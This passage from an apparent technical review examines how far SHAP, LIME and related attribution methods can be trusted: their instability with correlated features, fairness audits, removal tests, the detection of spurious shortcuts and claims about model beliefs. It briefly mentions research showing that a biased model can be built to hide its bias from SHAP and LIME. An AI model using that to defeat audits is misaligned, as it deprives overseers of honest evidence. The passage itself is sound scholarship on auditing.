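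The proof assumes that such a pair of models exists, and Caraker and colleagues show why collinearity tends to produce one. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two attributions swapped. Training is equally likely to produce either version, so any fixed ranking of the two features is wrong for half of the models. In gradient boosting, where each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, the feature used first accounts for much of the shared signal, which leaves less for the other. Random forests grow their trees independently, which spreads the credit more evenly.

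Two correlated features must also be about equally important for their order to reverse often between models. In the tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed in 48% of comparisons between models. Mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important than the other, and their order reversed in only 2% of comparisons.

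Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 tree ensembles on each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had its order reversed in more than 10% of the models. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. One such pair was enough for a dataset to count, so the 68% is a share of datasets, not of rankings, and datasets with more features had more chances to count. However, 20 models are too few to detect many borderline cases. When the researchers changed the ensembles' settings on eight of the datasets, between 50% and 75% of those eight were unstable.

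### The credit example and the average of 25 models

American lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model with two correlated features, income and the debt-to-income ratio. Depending on the training seed, SHAP might rank either one first, so the same applicant could receive a letter about insufficient income or one about excessive debt. They call this a coin flip, but the two features reversed in only 8% of cases in their simulated credit data. A different simulation, with five correlated types of income such as salary and bonus, supports the concern better. In it, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models was used to explain the decision.

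The researchers found no unstable pairs in real data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender. A borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much as the length of credit history.

The proposed remedy is to train about 25 models, average each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them, and report features as tied if the average doesn't separate them. This gives up completeness in exchange for stability. In one set of simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate below 1%. It worked less well for tumour perimeter and area, whose order still reversed in about 30% of comparisons between such averages. To get the flip rate down to 5%, the number of models has to be about

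M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference in importance between the two features and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For perimeter and area, Δ is about 0.15σ, so M is about 120. If Δ is zero, no number of models is enough and a tie is the correct report. Switching from marginal to conditional replacement doesn't avoid the problem when the features have equal effects.

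### One fixed model or many retrained ones

The theorem concerns rankings across retrained models. If a claim is about the model a hospital uses, a different ranking after retraining may reflect a real difference between the two models rather than an error in either explanation.

Suppose the hospital trains the invented risk model twice on records that include an inhaler prescription column identical to the asthma column. The first model combines low oxygen with the asthma column, and the second combines it with the inhaler column. With a baseline where all features are absent, SHAP gives asthma −0.10 and the inhaler 0 in the first model, and the reverse in the second. Each explanation is correct for its own model, but their average, −0.05 for each column, is not correct for either.

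Averaging attributions across retrained models is appropriate for a claim about what this kind of model tends to learn from these data. For a claim about the deployed model, the investigator should explain that model and mention the instability across retrained models as a warning about future versions. A claim such as "asthma lowers risk" also depends on the sign of the attribution, which a ranking of absolute values leaves out. How often the sign stays the same after retraining is worth recording separately.

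### Consequences for fairness audits

Caraker and colleagues apply the theorem to audits for proxy discrimination. In their example, postcode is a proxy for race and is correlated with income. If postcode and income are about equally important and an auditor flags the model whenever postcode ranks higher, the result depends on the training seed, and half of the training runs produce a flag. With three independent proxies like this, an audit of a single model would be right about all three only one time in eight.

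The researchers conclude that SHAP audits of single models are unreliable when features are collinear. This is right if the audit is meant to apply to a lender's training procedure or to later versions of its model. But if the deployed model relies on postcode, that reliance affects applicants whatever model another random seed would have produced, and the result of auditing the deployed model isn't random. The lender should repeat the audit after every retraining. A low rank for a feature shouldn't clear a model, because even the eighth-ranked feature can change the decision for some applicants.

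*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an audit method that doesn't need a ranking. It trains a second classifier to guess a person's protected group from the SHAP values of the model's decision about them. If the classifier guesses better than chance, the model treats the groups differently, even if both get the same share of favourable decisions. The result should depend less on which of two correlated columns gets the credit, since the classifier can use either. It still applies only to the model examined.

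### Remove or insert the top features

Attributions can be stable and still be wrong. A program that always returned +0.20 for age and 0 for everything else would give the same answer with any seed, setting or retrained model. Comparing SHAP and LIME might expose the error, but the two methods can also fail together. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that someone can hide a biased model from both methods by exploiting how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

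Removal tests check attributions against the model's outputs. In a deletion test, the investigator replaces features with baseline values one at a time, starting with the feature that has the largest attribution, and records the output after each step. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order. If the attributions are faithful, the output should change faster than when features are replaced or restored in random order.

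One can also compare the size of each change with the sum of the attributions for the removed features. This table does so for the patient with a risk of 0.45, using LIME's narrower kernel. A negative number means the risk rises.

| Features removed | Actual fall in risk | Fall implied by SHAP | Fall implied by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Low oxygen | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
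| Asthma | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Age, low oxygen | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Age, asthma | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Low oxygen, asthma | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

LIME is more accurate in four rows and SHAP in two. Infidelity, a common measure, is the average squared error over a chosen set of removals. If the investigator removes one feature at a time, infidelity is about 0.001 for LIME and 0.007 for SHAP, so LIME looks more faithful. But if they remove all three features together, SHAP has no error and LIME is off by 0.12.

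Larger comparisons have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes research in which the method that scored highest on one faithfulness metric often scored lowest on another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares metrics for tabular data, notes that the number of metrics leaves users unsure how to proceed. An investigator should choose the removals that match the claim. For a claim about how asthma affects this patient's risk, the relevant row is the one that removes only asthma. It shows that the SHAP value has the right sign but is half the right size.

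Removal tests can mislead when they create unnatural inputs. In the earlier model x₁ + 10·x₁·(1 − x₂), where x₂ always copies x₁, setting only x₂ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 11. This makes x₂ look very important, although the output equals x₁ for every input that occurs in practice. A grey patch over part of a photograph can also change a prediction because the training images contained no such patches. SHAP and LIME use similar replacements, so their explanations may pass a removal test that has the same flaw.

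Remove-and-retrain tests avoid the unfamiliar inputs. Researchers remove the top-ranked features from all the data, train a new model, and check whether its accuracy falls further than it does after they remove random features. *Position* reports that many popular methods did no better than random. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and the test examines a new model instead of the original. If the hospital removed the asthma column and retrained, the new model could use inhaler prescriptions instead and be just as accurate, even if the deployed model had relied entirely on the asthma column. To test a claim about a fixed model, it is better to keep that model unchanged and take replacement values from real patients who are otherwise similar.

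### What each result permits

| Check | Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | The spread is small compared with the attribution | Sampling noise does not explain the value |
| New random seeds | Signs or ranks change | None until the investigator takes more samples |
| New settings | The sign and approximate size persist | The value does not depend on the settings tried |
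| New settings | The sign or size changes | The value holds only for the stated settings |
| SHAP against LIME | They agree | The result is not peculiar to one method, but both may have missed a condition |
| SHAP against LIME | They differ on a matched set-up | The model may have interactions, correlated features or unstable regions that need a closer look |
| Retraining | The pattern persists | Models of this kind tend to learn it from these data |
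| Retraining | The ranking changes | No fixed ranking holds for models of this kind, but an attribution for the deployed model may still be correct |
| Removal or insertion | The output changes as the attributions imply, on realistic inputs | The features drive this output in the way tested |
| Removal or insertion | The output does not change as implied | The attributions do not predict these changes, or the altered inputs are unnatural |

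## How well attributions expose influences that nobody suspected

An investigator who suspects that a pneumonia model treats asthma as protective can explain its predictions for asthmatic patients and check the attribution for asthma. Someone who has never thought of asthma has to explain predictions for the right patients, notice one value among 46 and realise that its sign is odd. Much of the evidence people cite to show that attributions reveal unsuspected influences is really evidence that they can confirm suspected ones.

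### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known demonstration comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations help people recognise a bad classifier, so they made one on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. They then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. (Whether it believed something about snow or about light backgrounds is a separate question.)

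The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf photographed without snow and a husky photographed with snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, and the majority judgment was used.

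| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the task was easy. LIME scores regions of an image, and snow covers whole regions of a photograph. Both of the classifier's mistakes also pointed to snow, and twelve students had thought of it without LIME. No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the photographs a second time. The experiment shows that explanations help trained people recognise a visible flaw when someone asks them how a classifier works.

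The same paper has a better example of discovery, because nobody had planted the flaw. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94% accurate on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise. People without machine-learning expertise then used LIME to choose words to delete. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on religious and atheist web pages from elsewhere. LIME worked well here because each feature was a readable word and the misleading words were obviously irrelevant.

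### Flaws that the users did not know about

LIME and KernelSHAP can both confirm a planted flaw in an image classifier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, LIME's heatmaps scored 0.88 and KernelSHAP's 0.78 against a reference map of the background's importance. (A heatmap colours each part of an image by its attribution.)

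People used such heatmaps less effectively than one might hope. In the same project, 54 participants rated dog-breed classifiers using heatmaps from three other attribution methods. Most noticed that the flawed model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended selling the model. Its median rating was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the method.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious feature that the user doesn't suspect. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. To create such models, they added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. The models estimated bone age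 from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds.

They confirmed each flaw by adding the spurious feature to images that the model had put in other classes. A model counted as flawed if this moved more than 85% of them to the associated class, and as sound if none of the three features moved more than 10%. They then compared heatmaps from four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel. They did not test LIME or SHAP. These are the similarity scores for the hand X-rays:

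| What they compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model's heatmap with the feature's true location | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Flawed and sound models' heatmaps, feature present | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| Flawed and sound models' heatmaps, feature absent | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |

The heatmaps located the tag but not the blur, so they could not confirm even a suspected influence when the feature was hard to see. When the tag was present, the normal model's heatmaps looked moderately similar to the flawed model's, so a heatmap may highlight the tag even if the model does not rely on it.

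The bottom row represents a user who doesn't know about the feature and happens to look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps would not reliably alert this user. Their numbers don't clearly support this, because the flawed model's heatmaps did look different. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which they call weak similarity. But an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare its heatmaps with, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

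The 2022 project also included a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Only some were warned that the dog-breed classifier might rely on spurious features. Participants saw heatmaps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend deployment. Without the warning, the median rating for the flawed model was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any kind of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. With the warning, the median was still 3 for heatmaps and fell to 2 only for concept activation, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses in advance.

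*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection, because a measurable difference between explanations is useful only if someone notices it and understands what it means.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

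Attributions helped to find several shortcuts in networks trained on real medical data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The developers of those detectors had taken X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from separate sources, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, which suggested that they relied on shortcuts but did not show which ones.

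To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP. The attribution for pixel i is:

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

Here x is the X-ray to be explained, x′ is a baseline image drawn at random from training X-rays of patients without COVID-19, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method mixes the two images in the proportion α, measures how sensitive the output f is to pixel i, and multiplies this by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. E is the average over many draws of x′ and α.

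Like SHAP, Expected Gradients satisfies completeness, but it averages gradients along straight lines between images instead of averaging over coalitions. The two methods agree on the invented risk model if its formula also accepts fractions, but they can differ on other functions. For the function x₁²·x₂, with a baseline of zeros and both features equal to 1, SHAP gives each feature 1/2, while Expected Gradients gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) reports that averaging gradients over many baseline inputs often approximates Shapley values. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that Gradient SHAP, a common version of SHAP for neural networks, uses the same construction.

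The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues then trained generative networks to make uninfected patients' X-rays look like those of infected patients, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but often changed the markers and image borders too.

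Finally, they edited images by hand. Swapping the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The same swap lowered the log-odds by 5.63 for the infected patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the infected patients' X-rays, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

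The finding was only partly a discovery, because DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to expect a shortcut, and earlier research had already found that networks can exploit text on X-rays. The attributions suggested which shortcuts to test, and the edits showed that the networks used them. Testing at another hospital isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. Differences in patient positioning carried over between the study's datasets, so a network could rely on them and still do well on outside data.

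### Later successes and false alarms

More recent successes mostly involve flaws that researchers planted. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an emotion classifier trained on recordings with added coughs. Perturbation-based explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, and the paper argues that these explanations would have exposed the problem to someone unaware of it. This is plausible because a cough is short and easy to recognise.

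Discovering a spurious feature also requires explaining an input that contains it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) presents a method that combines heatmaps from many images into a table of image segments and can detect shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of the images. With a similar aim, Ribeiro and colleagues developed a procedure for picking a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. In their newsgroup experiments, people chose the better of two classifiers more often when the explained messages were picked by this procedure than when they were picked at random.

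*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) gives encouraging evidence for tables, whose named columns are easier to judge than patches of pixels. In its studies, 818 non-experts judged loan models using displays from SHAP, LIME and other tools. Showing explicit attribution values helped people detect bias, though the effect was small. But the survey asked whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", which told participants what to look for.

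Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a reason to doubt some apparent successes. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using photographs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The networks' AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common for both animals, which shows that they relied on it. A second group of networks was trained on photographs where the watermark was uninformative, and a third on photographs without it. Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance in all three groups. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% of the variation in its importance.

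Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly reflect how conspicuous each part of an image is. They want researchers to re-examine earlier successes, including a famous heatmap for a classifier of horses and cars that highlighted a photographer's watermark. Their experiments did not include LIME or KernelSHAP, and they looked only at the absolute values of attributions. The watermark in their experiments also seems to have affected networks trained without watermarks, because those networks' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most dog images and few cat images had it. An attribution to the watermark can therefore be right about one output and still be poor evidence that the network learned a generalisation.

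### Why discovery fails

An influence is harder to notice in attributions when it is spread over many features. An effect of 0.20 stands out if it belongs to one column of a table. But if 200 patches of an image share it equally, each gets 0.001, and a list of the top ten patches accounts for only 5% of the effect. This is partly why the blurred background was hard to detect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes a more worrying example, in which networks could predict patients' race from medical images although experts could see no sign of it. A diagnostic model could use such information without any single region looking suspicious.

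The investigator's chosen features may also omit the influence, as LIME's image patches omit sepia tone because they cannot represent it. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings. Scoring the words in a transcript would never have revealed this, because the silent parts contain no words. The researchers exposed the problem by restricting the input to audio that should have been uninformative.

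A reader can miss a spurious influence even when an attribution shows it clearly, because the highlighted area can look plausible. Chest drains, which doctors use to treat collapsed lungs, are a known shortcut in X-ray classifiers. A heatmap that highlights a drain also highlights part of the chest, where a doctor would expect the model to look. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) measured how strongly heatmaps concentrated on the chest and whether this separated correct findings from false alarms. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the AUCs for two networks were 0.48 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The networks' own confidence did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. These heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, but LIME and SHAP did no better on a smaller sample from one of the networks. This evidence is indirect,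 because a wrong prediction isn't the same as a spurious influence, but it is a good reason not to be reassured by a sensible-looking heatmap.

A developer can also build a model so that its explanations look harmless.

Some methods search for spurious features without using attributions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose simple patterns in training texts, such as the presence of a negation. They kept the patterns that predicted a label, then removed them from the texts to see whether the classifier's output changed. For classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, this test confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns in one network and six in another. The method also recovered known biases, though the language model's training data may have included descriptions of them. The search can find influences that no investigator suspected,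 but only if the language model proposes them.

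## How to turn an attribution into a statement of what the model believes

If LIME highlights the snow in a photograph that a classifier has labelled "wolf", an investigator can conclude that snow raised the wolf score for that photograph. The statement "the model believes that snow indicates a wolf" also implies that snow would raise the score in other photographs, and that this pattern amounts to a belief about snow rather than something that looks like it.

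### A defence of explaining decisions by beliefs

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends claims of this kind. He calls the snow explanation a "very pure case" of explaining a decision by a belief, because it has the form of a short inference from "snow in an image indicates a wolf" and "this image has snow" to "this image shows a wolf".

Zerilli argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision was justified from an explanation that cites something like beliefs and goals and lets them predict what the system will do. The explanation doesn't have to describe the network's inner workings, because people don't expect that of one another. For example, a council that bans tall buildings gives two or three reasons without describing what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks the same standard should normally apply when machines make such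 decisions. He expects these explanations to be no less reliable than people's accounts of their own decisions, partly because the networks he has in mind have no hidden motives.

Zerilli uses Dennett's intentional stance to attribute beliefs to machines. Some of these beliefs come with each input. For a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, they include the prisoner's age and past offences. Others are generalisations that the network learned in training and holds in its weights, such as that a serious offence by someone over a certain age means high risk. Zerilli calls these "built-in" beliefs and regards LIME and similar methods as attempts to state them. A short list of beliefs can be enough to predict much of what a system does. He cites research on an American risk tool with 137 variables, whose results could be predicted from only the offender's age and number of previous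 convictions.

The snow explanation shows why this approach is appealing. Snow isn't part of what makes an animal a wolf, so anyone can reject that reason without knowing how the network works.

Zerilli accepts that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary. Engineers need them to repair or improve a system, and everyone needs them when a belief explanation doesn't reliably predict the system's behaviour. He also suggests that people should expect more depth from very simple systems, whose outputs hardly count as decisions. People may also know a system's reason but be unable to tell whether it is a good one. His example is the link between asthma and recovery from pneumonia. But the missing information there was about hospitals, so even a complete account of the network would not have supplied it.

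Testing a belief claim by what it predicts is sensible, but a single attribution doesn't pass that test. Zerilli notes that a belief inferred from one decision may hold only locally and may contradict how the system behaves elsewhere. The wolf classifier responded to light backgrounds as well as snow, which shows how easily a claim can become too specific. A highlighted patch of snow fits "snow indicates a wolf" and "a light background indicates a wolf" equally well, but the two claims predict different labels for a husky on pale sand.

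### Are these explanations only rationalisations?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that LIME and SHAP can't reveal why a model made a decision. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which shows that the act was right. For example, a man who gives blood only to find out whether he has a disease has a motivating reason but lacks a good normative one, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. They say LIME and SHAP are meant to provide motivating reasons but instead produce after-the-fact rationalisations. They add that nothing like the beliefs and desires in Dennett's account can emerge from such a mechanical procedure.

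Their main evidence is that explanations change from person to person. If the same model refuses loans to Steve and Stacey, LIME can give them different coefficients, because it fits a straight line to the model near each applicant, and a curve can have different slopes at different points. This is a good reason not to apply Steve's explanation to Stacey, but it doesn't show that either explanation is false. In the running example, patients with low and normal oxygen should also get different explanations.

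"Rationalisation" is also a poor description of exact SHAP values, which are averages of differences between the model's outputs. The objection to saying that the model has beliefs is even weaker, since on Dennett's account a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. The mechanical origin of the evidence doesn't show whether attributing beliefs to the model does this.

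Defenders of LIME can also answer the objection with the philosophy of science. They can argue that a surrogate can help people understand a model even if it calculates something different and sometimes gets the output wrong, because scientific models often have both faults. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. No real molecules are like this, but the law still helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Biologists likewise explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These deliberate falsehoods, called idealisations, keep a model simple and isolate one pattern among many. On this view, LIME's linear surrogate is an idealised model of the more complicated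 original.

This answers the objection that surrogates can never provide understanding, but it doesn't make them a safe basis for claims about what a model believes. A physicist who uses the gas law knows roughly when the attraction between molecules is too weak to matter, but an investigator with one LIME explanation usually doesn't know what the surrogate has left out. In the running example, it leaves out the interaction between asthma and low oxygen, which the correct belief claim depends on.

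### What a value of −0.10 leaves open

Many different models would give asthma a SHAP value of −0.10 for the patient with a 45% risk, when the baseline has none of the three features. The table compares the running example with two invented alternatives. In all three models, this patient's SHAP values are +0.20 for age, +0.20 for low oxygen and −0.10 for asthma.

| Features present | Running example | Asthma lowers everyone's risk | Asthma raises this patient's risk |
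|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Over 65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Low oxygen | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Asthma | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Over 65, low oxygen | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Over 65, asthma | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Low oxygen, asthma | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The rival beliefs can differ in direction. In the last column, asthma changes the risk by −0.10 if SHAP adds it before the other two features, by −0.25 if SHAP adds it after one of them, and by +0.05 if SHAP adds it after both. Each case occurs in two of the six orders, so the attribution is their average, −0.10. But this patient has both of the other features, and with those present, asthma raises the risk from 0.40 to 0.45. It would therefore be false to say "The model believes that asthma lowers this patient's risk", even though the attribution is negative and correct.

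Candidate beliefs can also differ in scope, as they do between the model in the running example and the one that lowers everyone's predicted risk. A hospital that relied on the wrong belief would misjudge how the model scores asthmatic patients with normal oxygen.

A difference in content is harder to detect, because competing statements can fit the same attributions. In the running example, "asthma protects patients with low oxygen" fits, but so do "asthmatic patients with low oxygen receive intensive care" and Caruana's later suggestion that people with asthma seek care sooner. The model has no input for treatment or for how early a patient arrived, so its behaviour can't be evidence for one of these explanations over the others. An investigator who picks one is describing the hospital rather than the model.

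Finally, the rival explanations may differ on whether the model represents any proposition at all. A network that encoded "asthma lowers risk" as true and used that in its predictions could have the same attributions as the formula, so showing that a model represents a belief requires evidence from inside the model.

### Beliefs that receive no attribution

SHAP and LIME assign numbers to features of the input. The built-in beliefs Zerilli describes are in the model's weights, so they can show up in an attribution only through input features that cause the model to use them.

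The constant in the risk formula could express the belief that even a patient with none of the three features has a 15% risk of dying. If someone changed the constant to 0.25, every predicted risk would rise by 0.10, but the SHAP values would stay the same because the patient's prediction and the baseline would rise equally. LIME's feature weights would also stay the same, because the change would go into the surrogate's own constant. The attributions therefore can't show whether the model greatly overestimates everyone's risk by the same amount.

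SHAP values can also fail to show a learned generalisation because the patient doesn't trigger it. For example, the model gives a risk of 0.65 to a patient over 65 with low oxygen but no asthma. With the usual baseline, the SHAP values are +0.20 for age, +0.30 for low oxygen and 0 for asthma. Asthma gets 0 because neither this patient nor the baseline patient has it, even though the model contains the asthma pattern. With a baseline patient who has only asthma, the absence of asthma gets +0.10 instead.

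This problem is worse with images, because something missing from an image has no region to highlight. Suppose the wolf classifier labels a dog on dark grass "husky" because there is no snow or other light background. LIME can score the grass but not the missing snow, so a reader may conclude that the model believes grass indicates a husky.

An attribution method can't give credit to general knowledge that isn't in the input. If a language model answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, the method can give credit to "capital" and "France", but not to the stored fact that Paris is the capital.

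### How readers fill the gap

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, explain why people read more into an attribution than it contains. Drawing on psychological research, they argue that people understand behaviour through a causal story in which something in the world affects how an agent represents its situation, and this representation leads the agent to act. People also want a contrast case, which is what would have happened if the cause had been different. A feature attribution supplies the cause but not the representation, and it often leaves the contrast case unstated. Readers may fill these gaps by imagining what they would have thought in the model's place.

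For example, an attribution might highlight "Mexican" in the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" One reader may assume the model is responding to a country and contrast "Mexican" with "Indian", while another may assume it is responding to a type of food and contrast "Mexican" with "fish". Whoever is wrong will mispredict what the model does with other reviews. Jacovi and colleagues did not test this on readers, but other researchers have found that people make similar assumptions.

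*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes one such experiment by Schuff and colleagues, who highlighted random words in reviews as if those words predicted a positive or negative opinion. Participants invented reasons why the words were predictive.

Qu and colleagues studied words that predicted the opposite sentiment from what a reader would expect. They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews from five product categories, with 200,000 reviews in each. "Problems" predicted a positive review because customers wrote phrases such as "no more problems". "Fit" predicted a negative review of car products because people tended to mention fit only when something didn't fit.

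They asked 300 people, in six groups of 50, about such words. People who saw only the word guessed its direction correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. Only 25% of their answers both gave the right direction and correctly said that the system should treat the word as strong evidence. Another group, which also saw a pie chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews, gave more correct answers. But they struggled to describe situations in which someone would use the word that way, and they didn't find the system significantly easier to understand. People who saw example reviews or common phrases instead of the chart were better at describing such situations. The pie chart is the aid most like a signed attribution, since it gives a direction without a reason.

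The phrases can also mislead someone trying to find out what the model believes. These classifiers treated a review as a collection of separate words, so "problems" had the same weight in "no more problems" as in "nothing but problems". The phrases explain why the pattern exists in the reviews. A reader who concluded that the model believes customers are happy when their problems end would be attributing the reviewers' thoughts to it. An investigator who says that the pneumonia model believes asthmatic patients receive intensive care makes the same mistake by attributing the hospital's knowledge to the model.

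Professional experience doesn't reliably stop people from reading too much into attributions. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), researchers watched 11 data scientists use the SHAP software and a package for building readable models, and surveyed 197 data scientists. Jude (2020), in a summary with the same title, reports that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much.

Readers may also do better than chance with an explanation that contains no information. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to pick the more accurate of two models of Airbnb prices. People who saw SHAP values were right 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for people who saw random numbers in identical bar charts. The second group may have beaten chance because participants could also see the size of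 each model's error. The task didn't involve beliefs, but the small difference is a reason not to treat a reader's success as proof that they understood the attributions.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people reason from attributions by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output. Each case had five features, such as the alcohol and sulphates in a wine. When students saw signed attributions, they all eventually added up the bars for each label and chose the label with the larger total. Their reasoning varied more when they saw each feature's importance without its direction. Some looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the features' values. One student decided that a wine was type 1 if "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol, although a feature's importance also depends on its value.

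Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 335 people, after excluding another 165 who failed a comprehension check. They inferred each person's strategy by finding which of several simulated strategies best matched their answers. About 14% of participants seemed to be answering at random. Among the rest, everyone who could see signed attributions appeared to add them up. Once the attributions were removed, only 32% to 65% kept using that strategy, depending on the dataset. The others went back to watching a few features that seemed to matter. Even without explanations, people who had practised with them still tended to predict better than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something that carried over to new cases.

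A reader can add up the bars to recover the output they explain, without knowing what the model would do with a different input. For example, the reader could add +0.20, +0.20 and −0.10 to the baseline risk of 0.15 and correctly predict a risk of 0.45, but never learn that asthma matters only when oxygen is low.

### Comparing the rival beliefs

*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, by Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), offers three measures that are useful for comparing belief claims. In the experiment, 41 people watched animations of a player searching for keys in boxes. They then ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how natural it would be to say them. Ying and colleagues used a computer model of the player to score each statement on the following measures:

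- Accuracy is the probability that the statement is true, given what the player did.
- Informativity is how much the statement tells a listener who can see the game but has not drawn conclusions from the player's moves.
- Causal relevance is high if the player would probably have acted differently without the belief and would probably act as observed with it. The score also takes into account how likely the belief was beforehand.

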